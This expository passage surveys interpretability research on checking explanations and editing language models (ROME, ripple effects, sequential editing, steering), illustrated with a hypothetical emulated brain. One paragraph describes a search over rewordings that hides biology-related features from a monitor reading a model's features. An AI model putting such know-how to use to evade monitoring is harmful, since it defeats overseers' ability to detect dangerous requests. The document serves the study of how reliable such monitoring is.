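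An operator may not need to trace every mechanism this far down. For many purposes, it is enough to know when the oxytocin neurons release their pulses. The operator could replace the neurons with a few lines of code that reproduce those pulses, then check whether the rest of the emulation behaves as before, much as Nanda and colleagues replaced units with formulas. This works when a part affects the rest of the brain in one simple way and somebody knows what it is for. Nobody yet knows what code could replace a patch of cortex that helps the man recognise a dog, remember being bitten and decide to cross the road.

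## Checking whether an explanation is right

Researchers can find a circuit, give every part a sensible label, and still be wrong about how the network works. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches the computation the system performs. When researchers have no known design to compare an explanation with, they need tests that a wrong explanation would probably fail.

### Four checks, from weak to strong

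Suppose a team claims that the emulated man's fear of dogs depends on a group of neurons, G, which links the sight of a dog to alarm. The easiest check is whether the explanation correctly predicts when he was alarmed in past encounters the team already knows about. Passing this check is weak evidence, because the team built the explanation from those encounters, and someone who had read his diary could make the same predictions without knowing anything about his neurons.

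It is harder to predict what he will do in new situations, such as meeting a fox or hearing a toy dog bark. OpenAI's researchers did this for their sparse network, correctly predicting that it would miscount brackets after a very long list. But different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so even many correct predictions may leave the mechanism in doubt.

Interventions test the mechanism more directly. The team predicts what the man will do if it silences G, or patches G's activity into a copy of him who is looking at a sheep. But people usually find a group like G by trying many such interventions, so more of them may only confirm what they have already seen.

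The strongest check is to predict the effect of a change before anyone has made it. For example, the team could predict how the man would behave towards the neighbour's Alsatian if they halved the strength of G's outgoing connections and let him live with a puppy for a month. A redesign needs this kind of evidence because the other checks only test the explanation against the present brain, and two explanations can make the same predictions about the present brain and different ones about the redesigned brain.

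### Rewording a sentence

Many explanations of language models describe a stand-in for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. If the stand-in is faithful and the model is stable, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should leave the active features mostly the same. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five families of open models. In each sentence they chose a word with several meanings and noted the 20 features most active on it. Then they reworded the text before it by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word with a synonym, or having a language model rephrase the whole passage.

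They compared the two sets of features with an overlap index, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. If two sets of 20 share m features, the index is m/(40 − m), so an index of 0.27 means they share about 8 or 9 features, and an index of 0.05 means they share about 2. The table gives the index at the layer where it was lowest.

| Model and stand-in | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rephrasing |
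|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
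| Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

These figures are worse than ordinary rewording would produce. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the rewordings of a sentence and noted the lowest and highest value of each. A program then searched the whole range between these limits for the combination of values that changed the features most. This combination can take one value from one rewording and the next from another, so it may not match any sentence a person could write.

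One example is a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Ladner and Althoff built the range from minor rewordings, such as "somebody" for "someone", and searched it for a point that would suppress the four features related to biology. At one point, all four had dropped out of the top eight. Someone who monitored the model by reading those features would have missed the biological meaning, but the search caused this failure, and the synonym alone might have had very little effect.

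A search like this shows that the overlap can fall at least this far, but it cannot rule out a larger fall. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated a guaranteed minimum for the overlap. For each feature, their software works out the lowest and highest strength it can have anywhere in the range, and counts the feature as safe only if fewer than 20 others could ever overtake it. In the sixth layer of GPT-2, only 2 or 3 of the 20 features counted as safe. Retraining the autoencoder to withstand the worst cases lowered the proven upper limit on its error by about 90 percent, but hardly any more features became safe.

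Some of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word for 21 percent of the smallest rewordings. If the model computes something different when a word is replaced by a synonym, a faithful list of features should change too. An autoencoder that always showed the same 20 features would have a perfect overlap but explain nothing. An operator who tests an explanation of the man's fear by showing him the same dog in a different light should therefore also record his reaction. If the explanation changes but his reaction doesn't, the explanation probably includes something irrelevant to his fear.

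### Many explanations that pass the same tests

A tiny network can show how two explanations can fit equally well. It receives two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 if exactly one is 1 and 0 otherwise. Unit A computes x + y. Unit B computes 2x + 2y − 1, with negative results set to zero. The output is 3A − 2B.

| Inputs | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
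| Both 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A researcher who describes each unit as answering a yes-or-no question has to choose a cut-off for it. If she cuts A between 0 and 1 and B between 1 and 3, A means "at least one input is 1", B means "both are 1", and the network computes "A and not B". If she instead cuts A between 1 and 2 and B between 0 and 1, the meanings swap and the network computes "B and not A". Both descriptions fit every value in the table, which covers every possible input.

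She can decide between the two descriptions with an intervention. She gives the network one input of 1 but sets A to 0, its value when both inputs are 0. If the first description is right, A means "at least one", which is now false, so the output should be 0. If the second is right, A means "both", which was already false, so the output should stay at 1. The output is −2, which counts as 0, as it should under the first description.

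Interventions do not always narrow the choice to one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to do the same task with two layers of three units, small enough for a program to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each performed the task perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 sets of labels that were consistent with its activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms, looked for units whose values could represent the steps, and tested each match by swapping values between runs. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

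When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one either, and the team doubts that one extra unit is a good enough reason to reject a rival explanation.

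Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, up to four. A network with little spare capacity probably has fewer ways to do each job. This might be encouraging for brains, which do many things with the same neurons, but brains also have far more parts in which to find alternative circuits. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. The researchers accept that large language models may behave differently from their toy networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at scale should show why.

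### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

An intervention can also have exactly the predicted effect even though the explanation behind it is wrong. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a three-unit network whose output equals its input. The first and third units copy the input, the second is always zero, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Inputs of 3 and 5 therefore produce unit values of (3, 0, 3) and (5, 0, 5), and outputs of 3 and 5.

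Suppose a researcher believes that the network stores its input in the sum of the first two units. To test this, she runs the network on 3 and changes that sum from 3 to 5, the value it has when the input is 5. She splits the change equally, adding 1 to each unit, which gives (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as if the input had been 5. This seems to confirm her belief, but the first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always 0 in normal use. The signal normally travels through the third unit, which she did not change.

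Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 small when it had to choose between Mary and John. A program searched one block of units in the middle of the network for the pattern that best carried the order of the two names. Swapping this pattern between sentences with opposite orders reduced the network's preference for the right name by 47 percent on average, but swapping the whole block's activations raised it by 8 percent. If the block normally carried the order of the names, swapping all of it should have lowered the preference too.

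When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the pattern that could not affect later layers, its effect fell from 47 percent to 13.5 percent. A pattern in the stream of values passed from layer to layer kept nearly all its effect after the same treatment, so this check can distinguish a misleading pattern from a real one. Makelov and colleagues also show that permanent edits to a network's weights can mislead in a similar way, because an edit can work by opening an unused route whether or not those weights held the fact someone wanted to change.

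Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases in real networks to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patterns. The first objection has some merit even for the three-unit network, where the boundary between used and unused routes depends on how one describes the units, as Makelov and colleagues admit. In GPT-2, though, the mismatch between the pattern and the whole block is hard to dismiss as a matter of definition.

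Activating some group of neurons in the emulated man might make him flinch at a sheep through a pathway that dogs never trigger. Weakening that group would then leave his fear of dogs unchanged. The operator should also check that the group is active when he meets real dogs, and that silencing it during those encounters makes him calmer.

### One behaviour, several mechanisms

Two systems can also do the same thing in different ways, so each needs its own explanation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found two methods. The familiar one, which they call the Clock, adds numbers by turning around a circle, and the new one, which they call the Pizza, uses the same circle differently.

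The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, while the point halfway between 6 and 10 lies towards 8 o'clock, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4, modulo 12. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on the line through 2 and 8, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. For a wave k and modulus p, its score for answer c is

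|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is the distance from the centre to the midpoint of a and b. The second is the Clock's entire score. If a and b are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, their midpoint is at the centre and every answer scores zero, so the network needs other waves for which the same two numbers are not opposite.

Zhong and colleagues found that a transformer learned the Pizza method when they fixed its attention so that it could not vary with the input, while an ordinary transformer learned the Clock method. Other small design changes switched networks from one method to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side. When the team cut the representation of the numbers down to its three main circles, the Clock network still got every sum right, but the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4 percent. A researcher who had explained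 only the Clock network and assumed that the Pizza network worked the same way would have predicted no loss.

Later work complicates the contrast. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked one step of the Pizza only by running every input through a layer, without explaining how the layer carries out that step. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of one more abstract procedure. Each group of units narrows down the answer and the groups together determine it, much as the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 together identify a number below 15. This may well be right, but the two networks still responded differently to the same cut, so anyone planning to make that cut would need to know which network they had.

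Similar variety can arise in animal circuits. In crabs and lobsters, a small cluster of neurons produces a steady rhythm for filtering food, with groups of cells firing one after another. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, varying the connection strengths and cell properties. Widely different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result in a newer model. All the circuits in one collection fired in the same order, yet 7 of their 15 parameters covered more than 94 percent of the range the modellers allowed.

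*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that many settings of a circuit must lead to the same rhythm because the circuit has many more adjustable quantities than its rhythm has features. Disturbing the circuits, for example by injecting current, can reveal differences between them that don't show in the normal rhythm.

The simulations show that different circuits could produce the same rhythm, but not how much these circuits vary between real animals. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulations is an adequate way to settle this. One plausible cause of such variation is that neurons adjust their ion channels and connections to keep their activity near a target, which would let circuits become different while still working. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) cite evidence for this adjustment in *Compensation for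 Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*.

An explanation of one emulated person may therefore fail for another. Even if the team finds how the man's brain produces his fear of dogs, a woman's brain may produce the same fear through different connections, and the edit that calms him might do nothing for her or damage something else. Large brain structures are much the same in everyone, so it makes sense to start with the same regions, but what each person has learned is likely to differ more. Copies made from one snapshot avoid this problem at first, but they may become different as they live through different events.

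### Good enough for the purpose

Some researchers think it is a mistake to demand a single true explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view, on which an explanation is acceptable if it lets people predict and control what they care about. They also point out that physicists work successfully with two formulations of classical mechanics, by Lagrange and Hamilton, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

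This reply works as long as the rival explanations predict the same results for everything the operator plans to do. The two formulations of mechanics always do, but the Clock and Pizza explanations predict different results after a cut. An operator with several explanations of a fear needs to find the changes for which they predict different results and try those on copies, which full access makes easy. He does not need to find out which explanation is true in every detail.

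The team should write down the explanation's predictions, with numbers, before testing them, because it is too easy to look at a result and decide that the explanation predicted it all along. Someone else should then choose the situations in which to test the predictions. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability researchers to make claims that others can refute and reproduce.

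One explanation might be that G links dogs to alarm in the man, and another that G makes him jumpy about anything sudden. The team plans to halve the strength of G's outgoing connections. If the first explanation is right, his pulse should rise by less than 10 beats a minute when he meets a dog, instead of the usual 30, and he should still jump at a car horn. If the second is right, he should jump less at both the dog and the horn. The team also writes down what should stay the same, such as his memory of the bite.

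The operator then makes three groups of copies. One gets the edit and one gets nothing. In the third, the operator weakens the same number of connections elsewhere, to test whether any damage of that size would have calmed him. The operator again matches the random noise across the groups, and starts the copies from snapshots of different days, because a thousand copies started from the same calm morning would reveal little about how he behaves when tired or angry.

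If 300 edited copies in randomly chosen situations all behave as predicted, the true failure rate in situations of that kind is probably below about 1 percent, since the usual upper limit after n trials without a failure is 3/n. This test doesn't cover situations outside the range the team chose from. A second team should therefore search for situations in which the prediction fails, as Ladner and Althoff's program did, but include only those that could really happen.

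If a prediction fails, the team can revise its explanation, but the revised explanation has been built to fit the failed test. It therefore has to predict the effect of a new change, preferably of a different kind, such as strengthening the connections instead of weakening them. Ethics, as well as computing power, limits how many changes the team can try, because every copy is a person who is afraid of dogs, and many of these tests work by frightening him.

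## Editing a mechanism and seeing what else changes

Researchers have most closely studied edits that replace a single fact in a language model. A fact is convenient to edit because anyone can ask the model the same question before and after. It is also much simpler than a fear of dogs, so an editor who cannot change one fact without side effects is unlikely to do better with a fear.

### Rewriting one fact

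The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find where the answer comes from, the team added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually stopped the network from giving the right answer. They then reran the noisy version, restoring one activation at a time from the clean run. Across 1,000 facts, they found one important site in the middle layers, active as the network processes the end of the subject's name. Restoring a block of ordinary units there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, while restoring attention raised it by only 1.6.

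Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks work as a memory. One table of weights, W, receives a pattern of activations called a key, which here stands for "Space Needle", and returns another pattern called a value, which holds what the network has learned about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, a program first searches for a value v that makes the later layers answer "Paris" without changing much how the network completes "Space Needle is a". It then changes the table so that the key k gives v. In simplified form, the new table is

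W' = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the gap between the desired value and the current one. The rest of the formula applies this correction to every other key in proportion to its overlap with k.

Suppose W is a 2×2 matrix that returns every key unchanged, and the edit should send k = (1, 0) to v = (0, 1). The gap v − Wk is (−1, 1), so W' has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends k to (0, 1), but it also changes the output for a neighbouring key, (0.6, 0.8), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

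An operator who noticed this might repair the neighbour with a second edit of the same kind, sending (0.6, 0.8) back to itself, but this partly undoes the first edit, as the table below shows. Solving for both keys at once satisfies both edits but changes the output for a third key that the first edit had not affected.

| Key | Originally | After the edit | After the repair | Solving for both at once |
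|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.36, 0.64) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), neighbour | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), unrelated | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.75, 0.25) |

A real table has thousands of inputs and much more room, though superposition probably fills much of that room with keys that overlap slightly. The full version of ROME replaces kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where C summarises the keys that occur when the network processes a sample of Wikipedia text. This moves the side effects away from common keys and towards rare ones. If (0.6, 0.8) were by far the most common key in the example, the full formula would give almost exactly the last column. A similar edit to an emulated man would disturb his behaviour mainly in unusual situations, which the operator is also least likely to test.

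Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited GPT-2 XL rated the new answer more likely than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4 percent of cases on reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it rated the right answer more likely than the false one 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before the edit. The other methods they tested either failed on reworded prompts or also changed answers about similar subjects. After the Curie edit, the network wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit.

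### Where a fact is and where to change it

This looked like a clear case of understanding leading to a successful edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the understanding had helped. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. For many of these, tracing pointed to layers outside the range normally edited. The team edited each fact at several layers and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had found the fact.

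Hase and colleagues found that tracing results did not predict how well an edit would succeed. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. They also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation.

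Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because each layer adds to a running total. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, which hid the mismatch between tracing and editing results for individual facts. Tracing still helped by drawing attention to the end of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other words. Hase and colleagues tested only short English statements and fairly small models.

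So for the man who fears dogs, the place where his brain stores the fear may not be the best place to change it. The operator might calm him with the fewest side effects by weakening a pathway that carries the fear signal onward, even if the memory of the bite is stored elsewhere.

### Consequences that do not follow

A network that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether edited networks draw such conclusions. It counts only edits that worked, and only questions whose underlying facts the network already knew. Three editing methods, including ROME, averaged between 38 and 66 percent accuracy.

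The edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same person. Logical consequences were much harder, and ROME got only 26.5 percent of them right on GPT-2. On GPT-J, it got 53.8 percent right when the edited subjects were chosen at random but 5.5 percent when they were popular, probably because more of what the network has learned depends on popular subjects. In a sample of ROME's errors on GPT-2, the network kept its old answer 27 percent of the time, avoided answering 31 percent of the time, and otherwise wrote something wrong or irrelevant. According to Meng and colleagues, even the reverse of a fact needs a separate edit. Editing the Space Needle's location does not change the network's answer about which landmark Seattle is famous for.

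Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". This method beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another. A network given the fact as text can combine it with what it has already learned, whereas an edit at one point affects only the computations that pass through that point in the right form.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found a more basic failure in nine newer editing methods. In one example, they changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited networks then completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they also answered "English" when the prompt ended in "is not". When the researchers instead inserted the statement that her mother tongue is not English, the networks still answered "English".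 All nine methods also did much worse when the networks were asked whether the new fact was true or false. The researchers conclude that the edits tie a name to a word without using the meaning of the sentence between them.

They believe that this problem is inherent in precise editing. Their results don't quite show this, because an editor could include negated sentences among the examples that the new weights must satisfy. But the editor would also have to anticipate every other form in which the fact matters, and a person's beliefs matter in many more forms.

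Suppose that an operator alters the man's memory so that he remembers the dog licking his hand instead of biting it. He still has a scar, his mother still tells the story of the hospital, and he still takes the longer way to work to avoid the dog's garden. The equivalent of typing a fact into a model's prompt would be to tell him the fact and let him work out the consequences. That is a good way to change what he believes, but it may do little for the fear, since many people with phobias already know that the animal is harmless.

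### A thousand edits, then ten thousand

An operator improving a mind would probably want to make many changes. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made up to 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. With ROME, the network at first slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive. Then, somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made it lose most of the earlier ones, fail the ordinary tasks and stop taking new edits reliably. Such disabling edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

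Part of the sudden collapse came from ROME's original code. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that this code ruined the network's general performance almost at once, while corrected versions held up better. Flaws in the standard tests also made editing look more successful than it was. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that many tests fed the network the correct answer word by word as it wrote, and cut it off at the correct length. If the answer was "Horacio Coppola" and the network began with the wrong first name, the test supplied "Horacio" anyway and let it try the surname. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 2 write freely, six editing methods corrected 38.5 percent of the questions it had previously got wrong, while earlier work had reported about 96 percent. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was about 10 percent.

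Work from 2026 has improved on this, but unevenly. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a new method's overall score for applying edited facts under varied instructions fell from 67.3 percent after 20 successive edits to 59.2 percent after 40, on a model with 8 billion weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, got much further by making each new edit produce the same weights as solving for all the edits so far at once. Two leading methods broke down after about 2,000 edits made one at a time, although the network tolerated 10,000 edits solved for together. The two-unit example above shows the difference on a small scale. If the editor ignores earlier edits, each new one can disturb them, and the worst-case change to the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. If it protects the earlier keys, the change grows only with the logarithm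 of that number. If every new edit reproduces the solution for all the edits together, the change stays below a fixed limit.

Liu and colleagues' method does this by keeping a running summary of all the keys so far. After they edited 10,000 false facts into Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, the model still gave the new answer for 91.3 percent of them. It scored 70.5 percent on a general knowledge exam, compared with 72.5 percent after the first 1,000 edits. But it gave the new answer to only 49 percent of reworded prompts. Locality, which measures how often the network keeps its original answer to unrelated prompts, was 8.8 percent, and was already down to 11.3 percent after 1,000 edits. On a second set of facts, locality was 37.2 percent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the edits disturbed much that the exam did not measure.

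Other researchers leave the weights unchanged. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes a system that looks up relevant new facts, adds them to the question and lowers the probability of the old answer as the network generates its response. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that edits the weights but also rehearses earlier edits, and reports better generalisation after 5,000 edits. Rehearsal should suit an emulated brain, though it would require repeatedly checking all the intended effects of previous edits.

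### Turning a feature up or down

Steering is a gentler intervention that changes the activations while the network runs, without changing the weights. If d is the direction of a feature, the operator replaces the activations a with a + s·d, where s sets how strongly to push. When the operator stops, the network goes back to normal, so steering might be a good way to try out a change in an emulated person before making it permanent.

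Superposition causes side effects here too, because strengthening one feature can erase the reading of another. In the earlier example with three features in two units, suppose feature 2 is active with strength 1. If the operator adds feature 1 with strength 2, the reading of feature 2 falls from 1 to 0.

*AxBench* (2025) tested ways of making a language model bring a chosen concept into its answers. It compared steering with the features of sparse autoencoders to simpler methods, such as asking for the concept in the prompt or fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples). Even simple baselines outperformed the autoencoders. In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen found that autoencoders perform nearly as well on the same benchmark as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, if researchers choose and label the features with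 a supervised procedure. So some of the earlier failure came from choosing the wrong features or labeling them incorrectly.

This narrows the gap but doesn't make a strong case for autoencoders, because the improved procedure needs labelled examples of a concept, and anyone who has those can also fine-tune on them. Steering by features would be more useful where nobody can write an effective prompt or collect examples. For instance, an emulated woman may be unable to become less envious when asked, but an operator who had found the right feature could turn that feature down.

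### Whether understanding has produced a better network

Much of the evidence so far supports the objection that interpretability has few engineering results that compete with methods requiring no understanding. Simple probes beat autoencoder features at detecting harmful requests, and tracing where a model stores a fact gave almost no guidance on where to edit it. The sparse networks that OpenAI's researchers could interpret need far more computing than ordinary ones. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists whether and when anyone needs a mechanistic understanding as an open problem.

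There are exceptions. In 2022, ROME scored 89.2 on GPT-2 XL on a measure that combined making an edit, generalising it and leaving neighbouring facts unchanged. The next-best method scored 66.9. The autoencoder feature that exposed a flaw in Google DeepMind's data could also lead to a better detector, once somebody corrected the flaw. Designers noticed that some image-recognition transformers were using patches of empty background as scratch space, and improved them by adding a few blank slots for this.

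The last example is the closest to a redesign, since somebody saw what a network was doing and changed its architecture accordingly. But the change was small, and making it didn't require understanding how the network recognises anything. Networks have become more capable mainly through more computing power, more data and better training, and engineers generally find out whether a new design is better by training it. This history is a poor guide to what somebody could do with an emulated brain, because engineers who can train a new network cheaply have less reason to understand the old one. But it does mean that there is no established practice of redesigning a learned system from an understanding of its parts.

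Understanding a mechanism can be valuable even if nobody redesigns it. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from it that appear to go beyond existing human knowledge, and presented them to four top grandmasters as chess positions. All four became better at solving positions of this kind. The sample is small, and solving selected positions is not the same as winning more games. Still, the researchers transferred some knowledge from the network to people without altering AlphaZero, and the grandmasters learned it by ordinary study.

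An emulated brain might be useful in the same way. If researchers could work out what an exceptional diagnostician notices in a patient, they could teach it to others, including people who are not emulations. The pupils' own brains would connect the new idea to everything else they know, which is the hardest part of editing a mechanism directly.

### A brain that keeps changing after the edit

Unlike an edited language model, a brain keeps adjusting its connections in response to experience, by rules the operator didn't choose. The results an operator sees in the man an hour after an edit may therefore differ from the results a month later.

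Some of this learning would help. If the man is less afraid, he will probably go near more dogs, and most of them will be friendly. But one that growls at him could bring the fear back, especially if the edit weakened the connections without changing whatever made him learn the fear so easily.

Other changes happen whatever the emulated person experiences. Neurons tend to keep their average activity near a target, a process called homeostatic plasticity. For example, blocking activity for a couple of days in neurons grown in a dish strengthens their connections, roughly in proportion to each connection's original strength. Homeostatic plasticity can undo an edit or spread its effects.

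Suppose the man is tense all day, and a neuron involved gets an average input of 6 from a group of cells that keeps him vigilant and 4 from everything else. Its target is 10. The operator halves the input from the vigilance cells, which leaves 3 + 4 = 7. To get back to 10, the neuron multiplies all its inputs by 10/7, or about 1.43. The vigilance cells now supply 4.3, which undoes more than two fifths of the intended reduction. The other inputs supply 5.7, so the neuron responds 43 percent more strongly to inputs the operator never meant to change. If he had removed the vigilance cells' input altogether, the neuron would have multiplied the rest by 2.5.

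Real neurons have several such mechanisms, which work at different speeds and may not restore the target exactly. Still, the calculation suggests that weakening a group of cells that fires only when the man meets a dog should provoke little compensation, because the group adds little to any neuron's daily average. Edits to sleep, mood and arousal are more likely to drift, because these depend on cells that are active for much of the time.

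This kind of compensation may take days in a brain, so a quick test would miss it, unlike the Hydra effect in artificial networks, where later layers make up for a missing one within a single run. The operator could prevent it by holding the connections fixed, but then the man could not learn anything. The operator could instead lower the neuron's target from 10 to 7. That would work in this example, but he would need to know the rule and what else depends on the target. The emulation would also have to include these slow processes. Without them, an edit could look permanent only because the emulated brain had no way to compensate for it.

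### Removing a function and adding one

Most of the edits discussed so far weaken or replace something that already exists. Removing a function is easier in one respect, because breaking any necessary part is enough. It is hard, though, to find every backup route and to avoid breaking anything else. Someone who wants to remove the man's fear can at least describe success fairly simply, and can compare him with people who never had that fear.

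Adding a function takes much more information. When ROME appears to add a fact to a network, it relies on machinery that is already there. The network has an internal pattern that leads it to write "Paris" and a way of looking up what it has learned about a landmark, so the editor has to supply only a new link between the two. Someone who wanted to give the man fluent French would have no such shortcut. They would have to add tens of thousands of words, each linked to its sound, meaning, grammar and mouth movements, and all of them would have to fit the way his particular brain represents these things.

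Copying the necessary connections from an emulated French speaker probably wouldn't teach the man French. Two people who speak it equally well are likely to store it differently, just as two circuits can produce the same rhythm with different connection strengths. The copied connection strengths would apply to neurons that have other uses in the man's brain. To translate them, the operator would need to know how both brains represent language, which is much more work than finding where one of them stores a fear.

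With full access to an emulated brain, it would be easy to set any connection to any value, but nobody knows which values would produce a new ability. The only known way to find them is learning.

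## Changing how a brain learns instead of what it has learned

Engineers also improve artificial networks through learning. To build a better language model, they usually change the architecture (the number of units and the layout of their connections), the training data or the objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve) and train again, instead of correcting the old model's weights. They don't have to know what any single weight does. An operator might improve a brain in the same way, by changing how it learns and letting it form the right connections through experience.

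### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make the clearest case for this approach in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Students can understand the code after a course in machine learning, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt that they grasped how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They suspect that the brain's rules of development and learning are likewise far easier to understand than the connections those rules produce.

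Their argument depends on how far people can compress a skill. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games. Even if each rule excluded half of the remaining games, it would take more than 5,300 rules to single out one. People have written instruction books about Go for a very long time without finding a short set of rules for playing it perfectly.

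Lillicrap and Kording think most human knowledge is like this, because the world is full of facts that can't be derived from anything simpler. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. People have to learn such facts. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that a person recognises about 30,000 categories of objects and stores more than a megabyte of information about language alone. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them. The same may not work for a brain, because each neuron may be different and its state may depend on events as far back as birth.

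The argument is strongest against the hope of a short, readable account of everything a brain does, and applies much less to particular mechanisms. The network that learned to add had about 230,000 weights, but a one-line formula could describe what it did because addition is simple. Lillicrap and Kording accept that good models are possible where the world is simple. An operator who wants to weaken one man's fear of dogs doesn't need a summary of what he knows about balloons. Some of the evidence is also weak. Researchers had not managed to shrink networks for a standard photograph-recognition test much below 100,000 adjustable numbers, but this does not prove that no shorter description exists.

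Lillicrap and Kording argue that someone who knows a network's learning rule, architecture and objective can build variants of it for other tasks, while someone who has only the architecture and weights of the finished network can do little with it beyond the task it already performs. Their point has held up fairly well.

### The argument over 100 megabytes

A similar division may apply to brains, with the genes as the recipe. The human genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Lillicrap and Kording point out that much of this is repetitive and that it contains only about 20,000 genes. A human brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take more than 100,000 times as much space as the genome provides, so the genes cannot specify the connections one by one, and experience must supply most of the detail.

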